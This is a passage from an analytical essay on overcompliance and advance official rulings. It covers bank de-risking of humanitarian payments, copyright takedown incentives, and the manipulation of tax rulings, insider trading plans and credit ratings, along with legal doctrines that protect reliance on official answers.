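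Those 15, or 75 percent, don't show that delays became more common after an earlier survey by the same group, in which 37 percent of US nonprofits working abroad reported delayed transfers (Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits*). The recent question covered nine years, and the sample was tiny. The recent survey is better evidence that the licenses were not a general solution, because even among organizations with a strong interest in the subject, few could identify an improvement.

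Spencer and Alderson (2025) find that de-risking falls disproportionately on local organizations, notably those led by women or affiliated with the Muslim faith. *Debanking has spurred armed groups to storm charities, says new report* (Merrick, 2025) describes a study in which 42 percent of Muslim-led charities had lost banking services completely. The study attributes this to structural Islamophobia. A bank's incentives could make such bias worse, because a small charity brings in little revenue and the bank loses nothing by rejecting it, whatever the reason.

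### What still stops the banks

The Charity & Security Network also surveyed 11 funders and financial companies, only four of them banks. Seven named the cost of compliance as a main challenge in serving nonprofits. Six named penalties, and six named inconsistent guidance or overreach by regulators. Only two complained of a lack of clear government guidance.

Clearer rules alone may not solve the problem, because bank examiners, who inspect banks' controls, can demand expensive changes even if no payment broke the law. One respondent described examiners who questioned the source of a charity's money although most of it came from the US government. Another said banks were afraid of their financial regulators rather than the sanctions authorities. OFAC can license a payment, but an examiner can still criticize the bank for taking on a risky customer.

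Bankers with wider experience of sanctions make a similar complaint. In *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels*, Jaeger summarizes the views of a group that included experts from 15 global financial institutions. The group objected that supervisors know little about the humanitarian exemptions and tolerate no risk. Countries also word their exemptions differently, and counterterrorism laws may not contain the same ones. Banks have an interest in blaming their regulators, but these problems would plausibly explain why a license from one authority leaves them nervous about the others.

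The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main cause of de-risking. Only two of the advocacy group's 11 respondents named profitability as a challenge, but seven named compliance costs. Those seven partly agreed with the Treasury, because customers who are expensive to check are unprofitable.

Even a willing bank can't complete a payment alone. If a transfer passes through four banks and each independently accepts 90 percent of such transfers, only about 66 percent arrive. One nonprofit in the survey said its dollar transfers were stopped in New York and sent back. Aid groups often have no contact with the correspondent banks, so they can't explain the exemption as the group in Yemen did.

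Refusal can also defeat the purpose of the sanctions. Three of the 20 nonprofits had turned to cash or informal channels such as hawala, a network of brokers outside the banking system whose transfers are hard to trace. Another three chose an answer that covered every listed change, including this one.

### Copyright and the reward for removal

Websites that host other people's videos, pictures or writing are intermediaries too, and they can be liable if a user's upload infringes copyright. US courts can award up to $30,000 for each infringed work, or $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Section 512 of the copyright statute, enacted in 1998, gives hosts a safe harbor from these awards.

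Suppose a teacher uploads a lecture that includes a short film clip, and the studio sends the host a notice claiming infringement. The host keeps its safe harbor if it removes the lecture promptly and meets the other conditions, such as having a policy for banning repeat infringers. It must tell the teacher, who can send a counter-notice stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The host then restores the lecture after 10 to 14 business days unless the studio has gone to court. A host that follows this procedure in good faith isn't liable to either side.

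The host can leave the lecture up if it thinks the clip is lawful, for instance as fair use, which allows some copying for purposes such as teaching and criticism. But it risks losing its protection for that video. Even a 1 percent chance of a $30,000 award costs $300 on average, before legal fees. Removing the lecture costs almost nothing, and keeping it up is unlikely to earn the host anything close to $300.

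Davies (2020), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, describes section 512 as mediating between copyright holders and online distributors. A teacher who posts a lecture is neither, which may help explain why the law protects a host that removes the lecture even if it is lawful.

The main study of these notices, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), supports the worry about excessive removal. It examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million automated requests, most of them asking Google to remove search results. About 4 percent targeted material that clearly didn't match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter were questionable for other reasons. A questionable request may still concern a real infringement, so these figures don't measure the share of lawful material removed. They also come from search, where section 512 offers no comparable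 counter-notice procedure.

The companies in the study reported that users very rarely sent counter-notices. That could mean most removals were justified, since someone who uploaded a pirated film has no reason to object. But an honest user, such as a teacher who posted a two-minute clip, may also stay silent, because a counter-notice requires the user's name and address and consent to be sued in a US federal court.

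Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a host's survival either. In the lecture slides *Designing Optimal Safe Harbors & Immunities*, Goldman quotes the remark "Veoh is legal, but Veoh is dead" about a video site that Universal Music sued. The courts found that section 512 protected Veoh, but it went bankrupt during the litigation. Goldman contrasts the 4,104 words of section 512 with the 26 words in the central provision of section 230, another US law. Section 230 protects websites from most other claims over what users post, whether or not the sites remove it after a complaint. This takes away the legal reward for removing lawful posts, but it also gives people harmed by unlawful posts less leverage over the website.

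Sanctions exemptions and section 512 fail for different reasons. A bank is safe if it refuses an aid payment, with or without an exemption, and the exemption only somewhat reduces the risk of sending the money. Section 512 directly encourages removal, because a host keeps its protection by removing the material. Yet hosts would probably be more cautious without it. A site liable for every infringing upload might inspect everything in advance or accept no uploads. Section 512 probably increases the total amount of lawful material online, but it also encourages hosts to remove too much of what copyright holders complain about.

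### Which remedies could work?

The most direct remedy for banks is to lower r, their chance of a penalty. Debarre suggests that governments give banks comfort letters or safe harbors promising not to pursue them for certain humanitarian payments and to reduce the penalties for accidental violations. The JPMorgan case suggests that direct assurance can get a reluctant bank to act. For a lasting effect, the assurance would have to cover every bank in the chain, bind the examiners, and remain in force after officials lose interest in a particular payment. Jaeger's group recommends new instructions for supervisors to respect the exemptions and stop demanding zero risk, which may help banks more than another OFAC license.

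Debarre also suggests that governments pay banks to maintain humanitarian channels, which would raise f. This would help where the problem is the cost of checking, which legal assurances do little to reduce.

A penalty for wrongful refusal would raise w. In the example, a $60 penalty would be enough to offset the bank's expected loss. But it is hard to prove why a bank refused. The EU's Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, including some on Cuba and Iran, and Verdier reports an argument that it may make overcompliance worse. A company that fears US enforcement can't openly follow the US rules, so it leaves the whole market and blames its reputation or the risk of money laundering. Banks could do the same when they refuse charities, and nine of the 20 nonprofits in the survey had received no explanation for a refusal. A penalty would have little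 effect unless banks first had to give reasons that someone could check.

A duty to serve avoids arguments about a bank's motive for refusing a customer, because the bank must accept anyone who qualifies. The EU already gives consumers, but not charities, a right to a basic bank account. But an account is of little use if the bank or a correspondent bank can still block each transfer. The law would also have to protect a bank that followed the rules but was deceived. Otherwise the bank could be penalized whether it refused or accepted a customer, and its safest choice would be to leave the business.

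The obvious remedy in copyright is to punish false notices. Section 512 already makes senders liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material is infringing, but Goldman describes the sanctions for bogus claims as negligible. A company that sends millions of automated notices can make many mistakes without knowing that any particular notice is false. Congress could also make senders liable for carelessness, which would give them a reason to check. However, a photographer who finds her pictures on someone else's site might then be afraid to send a valid notice, because she can't be sure how a court would judge a fair use defense, while a large studio could afford the occasional penalty. Lawmakers could limit this deterrent to small senders by applying the stricter standard only to those who send notices in bulk.

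## How do applicants manipulate rulings and safe harbors?

Applicants may get a ruling that protects a plan the authority would have refused if it had understood it, or they may meet the conditions of a safe harbor while defeating its purpose. A company that sends a false copyright notice misuses a legal procedure for the opposite purpose, to get lawful material removed.

An applicant manipulates the process by changing how a plan looks without changing what it does. The procedure is working properly when the applicant changes the plan itself to make it lawful, for example by making a minor change the IRS suggests.

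### Five kinds of manipulation

The simplest kind of manipulation is to misstate or leave out facts. A manufacturer asking for a ruling on a tax-free spin-off might not mention that it has already arranged to sell the subsidiary, which could make the deal taxable. The old terms for this in canon law, the law of the Catholic Church, are obreption, which means telling the authority something false, and subreption, which means hiding something true.

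An applicant can also split a plan into parts that each look innocent on their own. Ates, Knobel and Meinzer, who write for the advocacy group Tax Justice Network, give a simplified example. A subsidiary in country A pays interest to a holding company in country B, which country A would normally tax at 30 percent. The group gets a ruling from country A that the payment is a royalty, which a treaty between A and B exempts. The holding company is incorporated in B but managed from country C. Country B taxes only companies managed there, and country C taxes only companies incorporated there, so neither taxes the income. The official in country A sees only the question of whether the payment is a royalty.

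Some applicants shop for the official most likely to agree. After a leak revealed a Dutch tax ruling for Procter & Gamble, the Dutch government reviewed about 4,000 rulings. Cobham's *Advance tax rulings* reports that it found 78 improper ones, often signed by a single local inspector instead of the specialist rulings team. Shopping is tempting when one inspector can bypass the specialists, though the review doesn't prove that the companies chose those inspectors on purpose. The Catholic Church's 1983 legal code restricts this kind of shopping. Someone whose bishop has refused a favor must mention the refusal when asking another bishop, who may not grant the favor until he has learned the first one's reasons.

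An applicant who learns exactly where the authority draws the line can design a plan to fall just inside it. This is harmless if the test measures what the lawmaker cares about, as when a driver slows to 50 miles an hour to obey a speed limit. It becomes manipulation if the applicant can pass the test without having the quality it is supposed to detect, as happened with credit ratings before 2008.

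Applicants and their advisers can also cultivate the official who decides, for example by meeting often and doing much of the official's work. The best-documented case is from Luxembourg.

### Luxembourg's rulings

In November 2014 journalists published hundreds of confidential tax rulings that Luxembourg had issued to multinational companies. A former employee of the accounting firm PwC had leaked most of them. Lederman (2024), in *The Untold Tale of a Tax Rulings Haven*, traces the practice partly to Dutch tax advisers who moved to Luxembourg when the Netherlands tightened its own rulings. They found a receptive official in Marius Kohl, who ran the office responsible for finance and holding companies until he retired in 2013 and could approve or refuse requests on his own.

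Many rulings concerned money that passed through Luxembourg on its way between two other countries. Huesecken's dissertation on tax avoidance describes one common scheme. A parent company puts money into a Luxembourg finance company, which lends it to a subsidiary in a high-tax country. The subsidiary deducts its interest payments from its taxable profit. The finance company passes this income on to the parent and deducts that payment too, because Luxembourg treats it as interest. The parent's country treats the same payment as a dividend and doesn't tax it.

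Luxembourg taxed only a small margin on the money passing through. Under guidance from 1989, the margin could be as little as 0.125 percent of the amount lent. A company that lent €100 million would have a taxable profit of €125,000 and, at Luxembourg's official tax rate of about 29 percent, owe about €36,000.

In *The State Administration of International Tax Avoidance*, Marian (2017) analyzed 172 of the leaked rulings. Kohl had approved every one and accepted each company's legal analysis as written. He approved about 40 percent of them on the day he received the request, although some requests ran to hundreds of pages. On 21 April 2010 he received at least 11 requests and approved eight of them, along with four earlier ones.

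The dates may make Kohl's review look more careless than it was. Advisers often met officials before filing a request, and when the papers mention a meeting, the request typically came more than five weeks later. The real discussion may have happened during those weeks, but the rulings contain no record of it. Almost all the rulings in the sample were for PwC's clients, and most date from 2009 and 2010.

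Ten advisers supplied almost half of the signatures on the requests. Raphaël Halet, another former PwC employee, testified that the firm prepared 30 to 40 requests every Wednesday and got most of them back from Kohl the same day. He also said that PwC staff kept government letterhead so they could print the final rulings for Kohl. Lederman found that 126 of the 172 requests (73 percent) in Marian's data were dated on a Wednesday. That supports part of Halet's account, but his letterhead claim is harder to check because a tax official refused to tell the court how the office worked.

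None of this proves that Kohl was dishonest. A Luxembourg tax expert told the *Wall Street Journal* that Kohl was careful to follow the law but took the business-friendly reading when he could. His government also had little reason to object, because the structures he approved accounted for up to 80 percent of the country's €1.5 billion in annual corporate tax revenue, according to the same expert.

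Marian concludes that Luxembourg was in effect selling tax avoidance. If so, the applicants didn't need to deceive the authority, because both sides gained at the expense of countries that had no say in the ruling. Most defenses against manipulation work poorly when the authority benefits from a wrong ruling, because they assume that it wants to rule correctly.

Luxembourg's rulings were also quick, secret, free and usually favorable, so applicants faced almost none of the drawbacks that, in Givati's account, deter American taxpayers from asking for one. Lederman attributes the demand for rulings to the administration's willingness to agree, companies' trust in the government, and secrecy.

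### What the rulings did to companies' taxes

Huesecken and Overesch (2019), in *Tax Avoidance through Advance Tax Rulings*, found that after companies obtained a tax ruling in Luxembourg, they had lower worldwide effective tax rates (tax as a share of pre-tax profit) than companies without rulings. In the version of the study in Huesecken's dissertation, rates for the 136 companies with rulings fell by about 4 percentage points relative to other companies in the year after their first ruling, and by about 2 points over three years. The average rate was 28 percent, so a 2-point drop cut a company's taxes by about 7 percent.

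As a check, the researchers pretended that each ruling had come two years earlier or two years later than it did. They found no significant effect in either case, which suggests that the drop was connected to the rulings. Another measure, the tax rate on US companies' foreign profits, showed no significant drop, but the necessary data were available for only 26 companies with rulings.

A ruling usually approves a new tax structure, so it is hard to separate the effect of the ruling from the effect of the structure. Some companies might have used the same structure without a ruling. Huesecken argues that the certainty of a ruling encouraged companies to use structures they would otherwise have considered too risky.

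Li, Lusch and Murphy (2024) also studied the leaked documents in *Tax Planning Through Advanced Tax Rulings*. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that companies recorded larger amounts for uncertain tax positions after requesting a Luxembourg ruling. They suggest that a ruling may have increased uncertainty in countries it didn't cover.

A law in force from 2015 set out Luxembourg's procedure for rulings. It replaced the single official with a committee, required companies to pay a fee of up to €10,000, and limited rulings to five years. Luxembourg decided 539 ordinary ruling requests in 2015 and 66 in 2022, while the share it refused rose from 16 to 30 percent. Companies' requests for pricing agreements within the EU fell from a peak of 398 in 2014 to four in 2022. The peak came the year after Kohl retired, so his departure alone didn't end the demand.

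EU countries also began to exchange information about rulings in these years, but this can't fully explain the fall in Luxembourg's rulings, because Lederman shows that the number in other European countries stayed fairly flat. Too much changed in Luxembourg at once to tell which reform mattered most. The fall in rulings also doesn't prove that tax avoidance fell. Lederman describes a later scandal over an alleged new procedure that would have given companies similar assurances less visibly.

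### Executives who plan their sales in advance

US law forbids company executives to trade their company's shares while they know important information that the public doesn't. Executives often have such information, so even an honest one may be afraid to sell shares to buy a house. Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000, gives them a defense. An executive who has no inside information can set up a plan that fixes how many shares to sell and when, or at what price. If the executive later learns bad news, the planned sales can still go ahead.

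The original rule didn't require any delay between setting up a plan and making the first sale. Executives could also cancel a plan at any time, so even someone who had no inside information at the start could profit from learning it later. Suppose an executive plans to sell shares at $50 next month and learns before the sale whether the price will rise to $60 or fall to $40, which are equally likely. Always selling or always keeping the shares would yield an average of $50 a share. An executive who cancels the plan before good news and lets it run before bad news ends up with an average of $55.

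Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found evidence of this pattern. Sales under the plans tended to come after a company had done well and before it did badly, and they earned larger abnormal returns (gains beyond what the market would normally have provided) than sales by colleagues without plans. Executives also tended to end their plans early when good news was on the way.

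In *Gaming the System*, Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021) identified three more specific warning signs of abuse: a short wait before the first sale, a plan that covers only one sale, and a plan whose sales start just before the company announces its earnings. Their data covered 20,595 plans and $105.3 billion of share sales between January 2016 and May 2020, according to the consultancy Vega Economics (2021).

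These signs make sense as clues because someone who wants to reduce their holdings gradually has little reason to set up a plan for a single sale the following week. Late in a quarter, a senior executive also often has a good idea of how the quarter has gone. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 38 percent of plans adopted in a given quarter involved trades before that quarter's earnings announcement.

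That isn't an estimate of how many executives cheated, because honest people sell shares at those times too. The legal blog Cooley PubCo (2021) notes that the researchers couldn't determine whether any executive who beat the market had used inside information.

In 2024, a jury convicted Terren Peizer of insider trading in the first US criminal prosecution based entirely on the use of Rule 10b5-1 trading plans. In 2021, as executive chairman of the health company Ontrak, Peizer learned that its largest customer might leave. He then set up two plans and started selling shares on the next trading day after each one.

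The SEC tightened the conditions in December 2022. Directors and officers must now wait between 90 and 120 days before the first sale and certify that they have no inside information. Most other employees must wait 30 days. Insiders may adopt only one single-sale plan in any 12-month period, according to NASPP, a trade association for people who run employee share plans. The SEC also restricts overlapping plans, because an insider could otherwise set up several and cancel those that turned out unfavorable. Companies must disclose when their directors and officers adopt or end a plan.

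Most inside information goes out of date during the waiting period before the first sale. An executive can still cancel a plan after learning good news, but the disclosure makes the cancellation easier to notice.

To judge the reform, researchers would need to check whether sales under the plans still tend to come before bad news, and cancellations before good news. They would also need to check whether executives who used to abuse the plans now sell shares without one. A drop in the warning signs would be poor evidence that the reform worked, because the new conditions forbid some of them outright.

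### Securities built to get a good rating

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks combined mortgages and other debts into pools and sold securities backed by the payments. They divided each pool into layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top one could be fairly safe even if many of the debts weren't. Rating agencies graded the layers. Many investors wanted or needed the highest grade, AAA, so a bank could earn more by getting the agency to give that grade to more of the pool.

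The agencies let banks see and use their rating models. A bank could run a proposed pool through the model, replace some of the loans and try again until the top layer just qualified. The bank could then benefit from anything that affected the real risk but not the model's result.

In *The Big Short* (2010), the journalist Michael Lewis reports that the rating agencies looked at the average credit score of the borrowers in a pool, and that banks aimed for an average of about 615. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of borrowers with a score of 680 default, 10 percent of those with 615, and 30 percent of those with 550. A pool split equally between scores of 680 and 550 also averages 615, but 17.5 percent of its borrowers default, compared with 10 percent in a pool where everyone has a score of 615. Lewis drew heavily on investors who had bet against these securities, and the agencies'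 models also used other information, but his account shows how a bank could exploit an average.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings*, studied securities backed mostly by company loans. Most of the securities' value was rated AAA, although the underlying loans had an average rating of B+, well below investment grade. The securities also had very similar structures, as one would expect if banks were designing them to fit the same model. The gap between the ratings doesn't prove manipulation, because the pool of loans is divided into layers in order to protect the top one.

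In 2011 a US Senate subcommittee reported that rating agencies had downgraded to junk more than 90 percent of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007. Manipulation can't explain all of that failure, because the agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

Besides being able to see the model, the bank paid for the rating and could take its business to another agency. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 deals and found that a leading agency often gave a AAA rating to a larger share of a deal than its own main model supported. Keeping the model secret would have made it harder for banks to design securities that just passed, but it wouldn't have stopped them from shopping for a generous agency.

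### An answer that depends on the facts

The oldest defense against false statements is to make an answer valid only if the applicant's facts are true. Roman emperors answered legal questions from private people in written replies called rescripts. The emperor's office couldn't easily investigate a boundary dispute in Egypt, so it stated the law on the facts the petitioner described, and a local judge could then check whether they were true. In 477 the emperor Zeno required every rescript to include the condition that the petition was true.

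Medieval popes also governed through rescripts. Around 1200, Pope Innocent III distinguished petitioners who lied out of malice from those who made a mistake through ignorance. The liars lost the whole benefit of the rescript, while the others could sometimes keep part of it. Under the 1983 Code of Canon Law, a false statement invalidates a rescript only if none of the reasons given for the request is true. Hiding a fact also invalidates it if the law required the petitioner to state that fact.

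Modern tax authorities, including the IRS, use the same condition. Under Luxembourg's 2015 law, a ruling doesn't bind the tax administration if the facts were incomplete or inaccurate, or if the company carried out a different plan. It also stops being binding if it turns out to conflict with national, European or international law. That last exception goes much further than the Roman condition, because even an honest applicant bears the risk that the official misunderstood the law.

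The condition lets the authority answer questions without investigating every applicant's account in advance. An applicant who lies gets no valid protection and creates written evidence of the lie. Lying can still benefit the applicant, though, if the ruling makes an examiner less likely to look closely at the plan. The authority therefore has to check the facts in at least some cases after issuing a ruling.

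According to a 1999 report, Luxembourg said that the condition normally made it unnecessary to investigate before issuing a ruling. That would be reasonable if officials were likely to check later. But Luxembourg gained revenue from these companies, so it had little reason to look for mistakes that mainly cost other countries money.

A strict disclosure condition can also bring back the uncertainty the ruling was supposed to remove. A small charity may not know which facts matter legally and may leave one out by accident. If any omission cancels the ruling, the charity can't safely rely on it. An authority can reduce this problem by listing the facts it needs and keeping the ruling in force when an honestly omitted fact wouldn't have changed it.

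### Looking at the whole plan

An applicant can mislead with true facts by describing only part of a plan. US courts respond by treating linked steps as a single transaction for tax purposes. *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) is an early example. Evelyn Gregory wanted shares that her company owned, but if the company had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, and closed it a few days later so that the shares passed to her. She claimed that this was a reorganization, which had better tax treatment. The steps fit the wording of the law, but the Supreme Court decided that together they were just a way to give her the shares.

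Courts may treat separate steps as one transaction if the parties committed themselves to all of them at the start, if they always intended the final result, or if one step would have been pointless without the others. For similar reasons, the IRS ordinarily won't rule on only part of an integrated plan.

This makes it harder to get approval for harmless-looking fragments, but also creates some doubt for honest companies. Suppose a company completes a tax-free spin-off and receives an unexpected offer for the subsidiary a year later. If it accepts, it may have to show that it hadn't planned the sale all along.

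An authority also can't link steps it doesn't know about, which is a particular problem when the steps take place in different countries. EU and OECD rules now require many countries to send each other summaries of cross-border rulings. Ates and colleagues cite the European Court of Auditors, which found that the summaries sometimes lacked the detail needed to understand them. Officials also found it hard to know when to ask for more. Ates and colleagues propose that each ruling describe the full scheme, including any other rulings it depends on. This would address the splitting problem more directly than exchanging the text of a ruling that looks harmless by itself.

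Publication is more useful against favoritism. Cobham argues that governments should publish advance tax rulings or abolish them, and Lederman favors publishing them with the identifying details removed. Givati expects publication to make officials less generous. That would hurt honest applicants in the United States, but it would have helped in Luxembourg. Other countries could also have seen the rulings that reduced their tax revenue, and competitors could have asked for the same treatment.

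Publication can also help advisers find the exact limit of what an authority will accept, as the rating models did for banks. It may also discourage people from asking. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors are avoiding rulings as disclosure requirements increase. Some may have wanted special treatment, while others may have lawful plans they don't want competitors to see. We can't tell from a fall in requests which group has left.

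### How manipulation burdens honest applicants

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem, called strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, model it as a game. A decision-maker first announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people based on their features. Each person then decides whether to spend money or effort changing those features to get accepted.

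Suppose a person with true features x can present features y instead, at a cost of c(x, y). Acceptance is worth b, and f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. The person chooses y to make this as large as possible:

b f(y) − c(x, y)

The decision-maker knows that people will do this and chooses the rule accordingly.

In the simplest case, each plan has a single safety score, and making the score look one point higher costs k. An applicant who gains b from approval will pay to inflate the score by at most b/k points. If the authority announces a passing score of t, every plan with a true score of at least t − b/k can pass. To approve only plans with a true score of s or more, the authority should therefore set the passing score at s + b/k.

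For example, suppose a plan is safe enough if its true score is at least 6. Approval is worth 10 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 4, perhaps for consultants who make the paperwork look better without making the plan safer. Applicants will therefore pay for at most 2.5 extra points. The formula gives a passing score of 8.5, but 8 is enough here because true scores are whole numbers, so the best unsafe plan has a true score of 5 and can reach only 7.5.

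| True score | Passing score of 6 | Passing score of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Doesn't pass | Doesn't pass |
| 4 | Passes after spending 8 | Doesn't pass |
| 5 | Passes after spending 4 | Doesn't pass |
| 6 | Passes at no cost | Passes after spending 8 |
| 7 | Passes at no cost | Passes after spending 4 |
| 8 | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost |

With a passing score of 6, two unsafe plans are approved. Raising it to 8 keeps them out, but two applicants with safe plans now have to exaggerate to get the approval they deserve. Applicants spend 12 in total in both cases, but with the higher passing score, those with safe plans spend it instead of those with unsafe ones.

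Approval may be too expensive for some honest applicants. If a small charity with a true score of 6 has to spend 6 on each extra point, reaching 8 would cost 12, more than the approval is worth. Because other applicants might have exaggerated their plans, the charity gives up one that should have qualified. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, 2019) finds that a decision-maker who becomes more accurate by anticipating manipulation also increases the burden on qualified people. The burden can fall most heavily on groups that already find it harder to qualify.

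The waiting period for executives' trading plans similarly makes abuse harder, but an honest executive who needs money for a divorce settlement also has to wait at least 90 days.

The example assumes that spending money changes only how a plan looks. If the money paid for better brakes or stronger locks, the plan would become safer and the spending wouldn't be wasted. The example also assumes that the authority knows how much approval is worth and how much exaggeration costs. If the authority overestimates how far applicants can exaggerate, it will set the passing score too high and turn away even more safe plans.

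An authority could try to prevent manipulation by keeping the passing score secret, but then honest applicants wouldn't know what they had to do either. They would face the same doubt that leads people to overcomply.

Making exaggeration more expensive is better. Suppose spot checks and penalties raise the expected cost of each false point from 4 to 12. The applicant with a true score of 5 would no longer gain by faking a 6. The authority could then leave the passing score at 6, and applicants with safe plans would pass without spending anything to look safer.

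## What holds an authority to the answer it gave?

An honest applicant who gets a favorable answer still risks the authority changing its mind. An answer that it can withdraw after the money is spent will do little to reassure someone who drops lawful plans out of caution.

### When asking stops paying

In the earlier example, a plan is worth 10 to the applicant, there is a 30 percent chance that the law forbids it, the sanction is 50 and asking costs 1. Asking was worth 6 on average. Now let r be the chance that the authority reverses a favorable answer and imposes the sanction for what the applicant has already done. The value of asking becomes

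(1 − p)(B − rS) − c = 6 − 35r

An applicant who would otherwise abstain stops asking once r passes about 17 percent. One who would otherwise act, with a 50 percent chance of detection, can get 2.5 by acting without asking and so stops asking at 10 percent. Once r reached 20 percent, even a free answer would be useless to the first applicant, because the expected sanction if the authority did not stand by its answer, weighted by the chance of that happening, would equal the plan's whole value.

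A lot depends on what a reversal costs. In the last two rows of the table, the plan runs for ten years, and the authority reverses its answer after five but lets the applicant keep what it has already earned.

| What a reversal costs the applicant | Value of asking | Asking beats abstaining while r is below |
|---|---|---|
| The sanction of 50 | 6 − 35r | 17% |
| Repayment of the whole gain of 10 | 6 − 7r | 86% |
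| The second half of the gain, 5 | 6 − 3.5r | Any value |
| The second half of an income of 30, after investing 20 at the start | 6 − 10.5r | 57% |

Revoking an answer only for the future protects a consultant with few upfront costs much better than a manufacturer who has to build a factory first.

### Laws that protect reliance

The strongest protection is a statute that makes the answer binding. Under US campaign finance law, a person who follows a Federal Election Commission advisory opinion in good faith is safe from that law's penalties. This protection extends to anyone else whose activity is essentially the same. A tax ruling doesn't give other companies that much protection. When the IRS revokes a ruling, it usually does so only for the future, but this practice protects taxpayers less than a statute would.

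A statute can also give people a defense against private lawsuits. The Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 protects an employer who relied in good faith on a written interpretation from the federal office that enforces the minimum wage. The employer can use this defense against employees as well as the government, even if a court later decides that the interpretation was wrong. This gives the employer certainty, but employees lose wages that the law entitled them to.

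English courts developed the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which a court may stop a public body from going back on a clear assurance when that would be unfair. In the leading tax case, MFK Underwriting, reported in 1990, taxpayers complained that the Inland Revenue, then Britain's tax authority, had departed from earlier assurances. They lost, but courts still use the test set out in Lord Justice Bingham's judgment.

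According to Maugham's *What can you legitimately expect*, the assurance must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification," and the court reads it as an ordinarily sophisticated taxpayer would. The taxpayer has duties too, since "fairness is not a one-way street," as Bingham put it in a passage quoted in *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn*. The taxpayer must put "all his cards face upwards on the table," which Monckton Chambers' *The Quick Guide to Legitimate Expectation in Tax Cases* (2018) takes to mean giving full details of the plan, stating the ruling sought and making plain that a considered answer is wanted.

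The disclosure condition goes further than the rule that false facts void a ruling, because it also denies protection to someone who asks a casual question and later treats the reply as a promise. A small business without a lawyer may find it hard to tell whether its question qualifies for protection.

Later cases show what can go wrong for a taxpayer who relies on the doctrine. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex p Matrix Securities Ltd* (1994), a local inspector had assured the promoter of a property investment scheme that investors would get tax relief. The head office had written earlier that local assurances wouldn't be binding. It revoked this one, and the House of Lords ruled against the promoter.

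The taxpayer Hely-Hutchinson lost in 2017 for a different reason. He had a legitimate expectation based on published guidance about capital losses, but withdrawing the guidance only returned him to the position he was in when he committed to the transactions. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) reports that the court considered this lack of harm a powerful, though not decisive, factor. That is a sensible limit for reducing overcompliance, since protection matters most for people who went ahead because of the answer, which Hely-Hutchinson had not done.

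The court that hears the case may also lack the power to apply the doctrine. In *MWL International Ltd & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), two companies had agreed with an inspector on how certain company cars would count for social insurance contributions, but the tax authority later tried to collect contributions retrospectively. One issue was whether the lower tribunal had the power to decide if the companies had a legitimate expectation. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the companies' appeal.

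An authority can't bind itself by a promise it has no power to make, either. Taxation (2002) reports on a forward tax agreement, which fixed some people's tax terms for years ahead. A Scottish judge found that the Revenue had no power to make it. He would have struck it down anyway because the taxpayers hadn't disclosed everything. So an applicant has to know the limits of the authority's powers as well as those of the rule.

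### Mistaken advice in the United States

American law gives less help when no statute protects the person who asked. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, received a disability pension for poor eyesight and drove a school bus part time. In 1986 he had a chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. The office told him he would lose it only if he earned at least 80 percent of his old job's current pay for two years in a row, and gave him an official form that said the same. But Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982. Richmond earned $19,936 and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

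In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond argued that the government was estopped, meaning that it couldn't go back on a statement he had relied on. The US Supreme Court's majority rejected this argument because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when a law authorizes them. If wrong advice could authorize a payment, officials who disliked a limit set by Congress could get around it by telling people it didn't apply.

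The Court also doubted that holding the government to its advice would make the advice more reliable. It predicted that agencies would limit their liability by giving less advice, and that people who couldn't afford a lawyer would suffer most.

That is a good argument about the kind of free help Richmond asked for, although the Court offered no data to support it. It is much less convincing for a formal ruling like the IRS's, which a specialist gives after a long and expensive application. An authority that takes that much care can stand by the result. A sensible system might make formal rulings binding and telephone advice nonbinding, as long as it tells people which they are getting.

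The decision covers only claims for public money. Justice White, who agreed with it, saw a great difference between making the government pay what a statute forbids and stopping it from using its discretion to enforce a rule. People who overcomply usually fear enforcement, so enforcement cases matter more to them. The Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed in those cases, but it had reversed every lower court finding of estoppel it had reviewed, so a cautious person could hardly rely on it.

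Congress can fix the problem for particular groups. In 1989 it did so for people who hadn't applied for certain Social Security benefits because an official had misinformed them. The law now treats them as having applied when they received the wrong information or when they became eligible, whichever was later.

### Apple's Irish rulings

The best-known case of an answer that failed to protect the applicant is Apple's. Two of its companies were incorporated in Ireland but weren't tax resident there, and Ireland taxed only the profits of their Irish branches. Apple Sales International bought Apple products from manufacturers and sold them across Europe, the Middle East, Africa and India. Apple Operations Europe made certain computers.

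Lexxion's *Although Member States Are Free to Determine their Tax Systems* describes the formulas the Irish tax authority agreed on for those profits in 1991. The sales branch's taxable profit would be 12.5 percent of its operating costs, excluding goods for resale, and the manufacturing branch's would be 65 percent of its operating costs. A second ruling in 2007 revised the formulas, but the sales branch's taxable profit still depended on its costs, not its sales.

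The result favored Apple more as sales grew. In 2011 the sales company recorded about €16 billion in profits, of which about €50 million was taxable in Ireland, according to the European Commission's *Ireland gave illegal tax benefits to Apple worth up to €13 billion* (2016). The company attributed the rest to a "head office" that had no employees, premises or home country, so no country taxed those profits.

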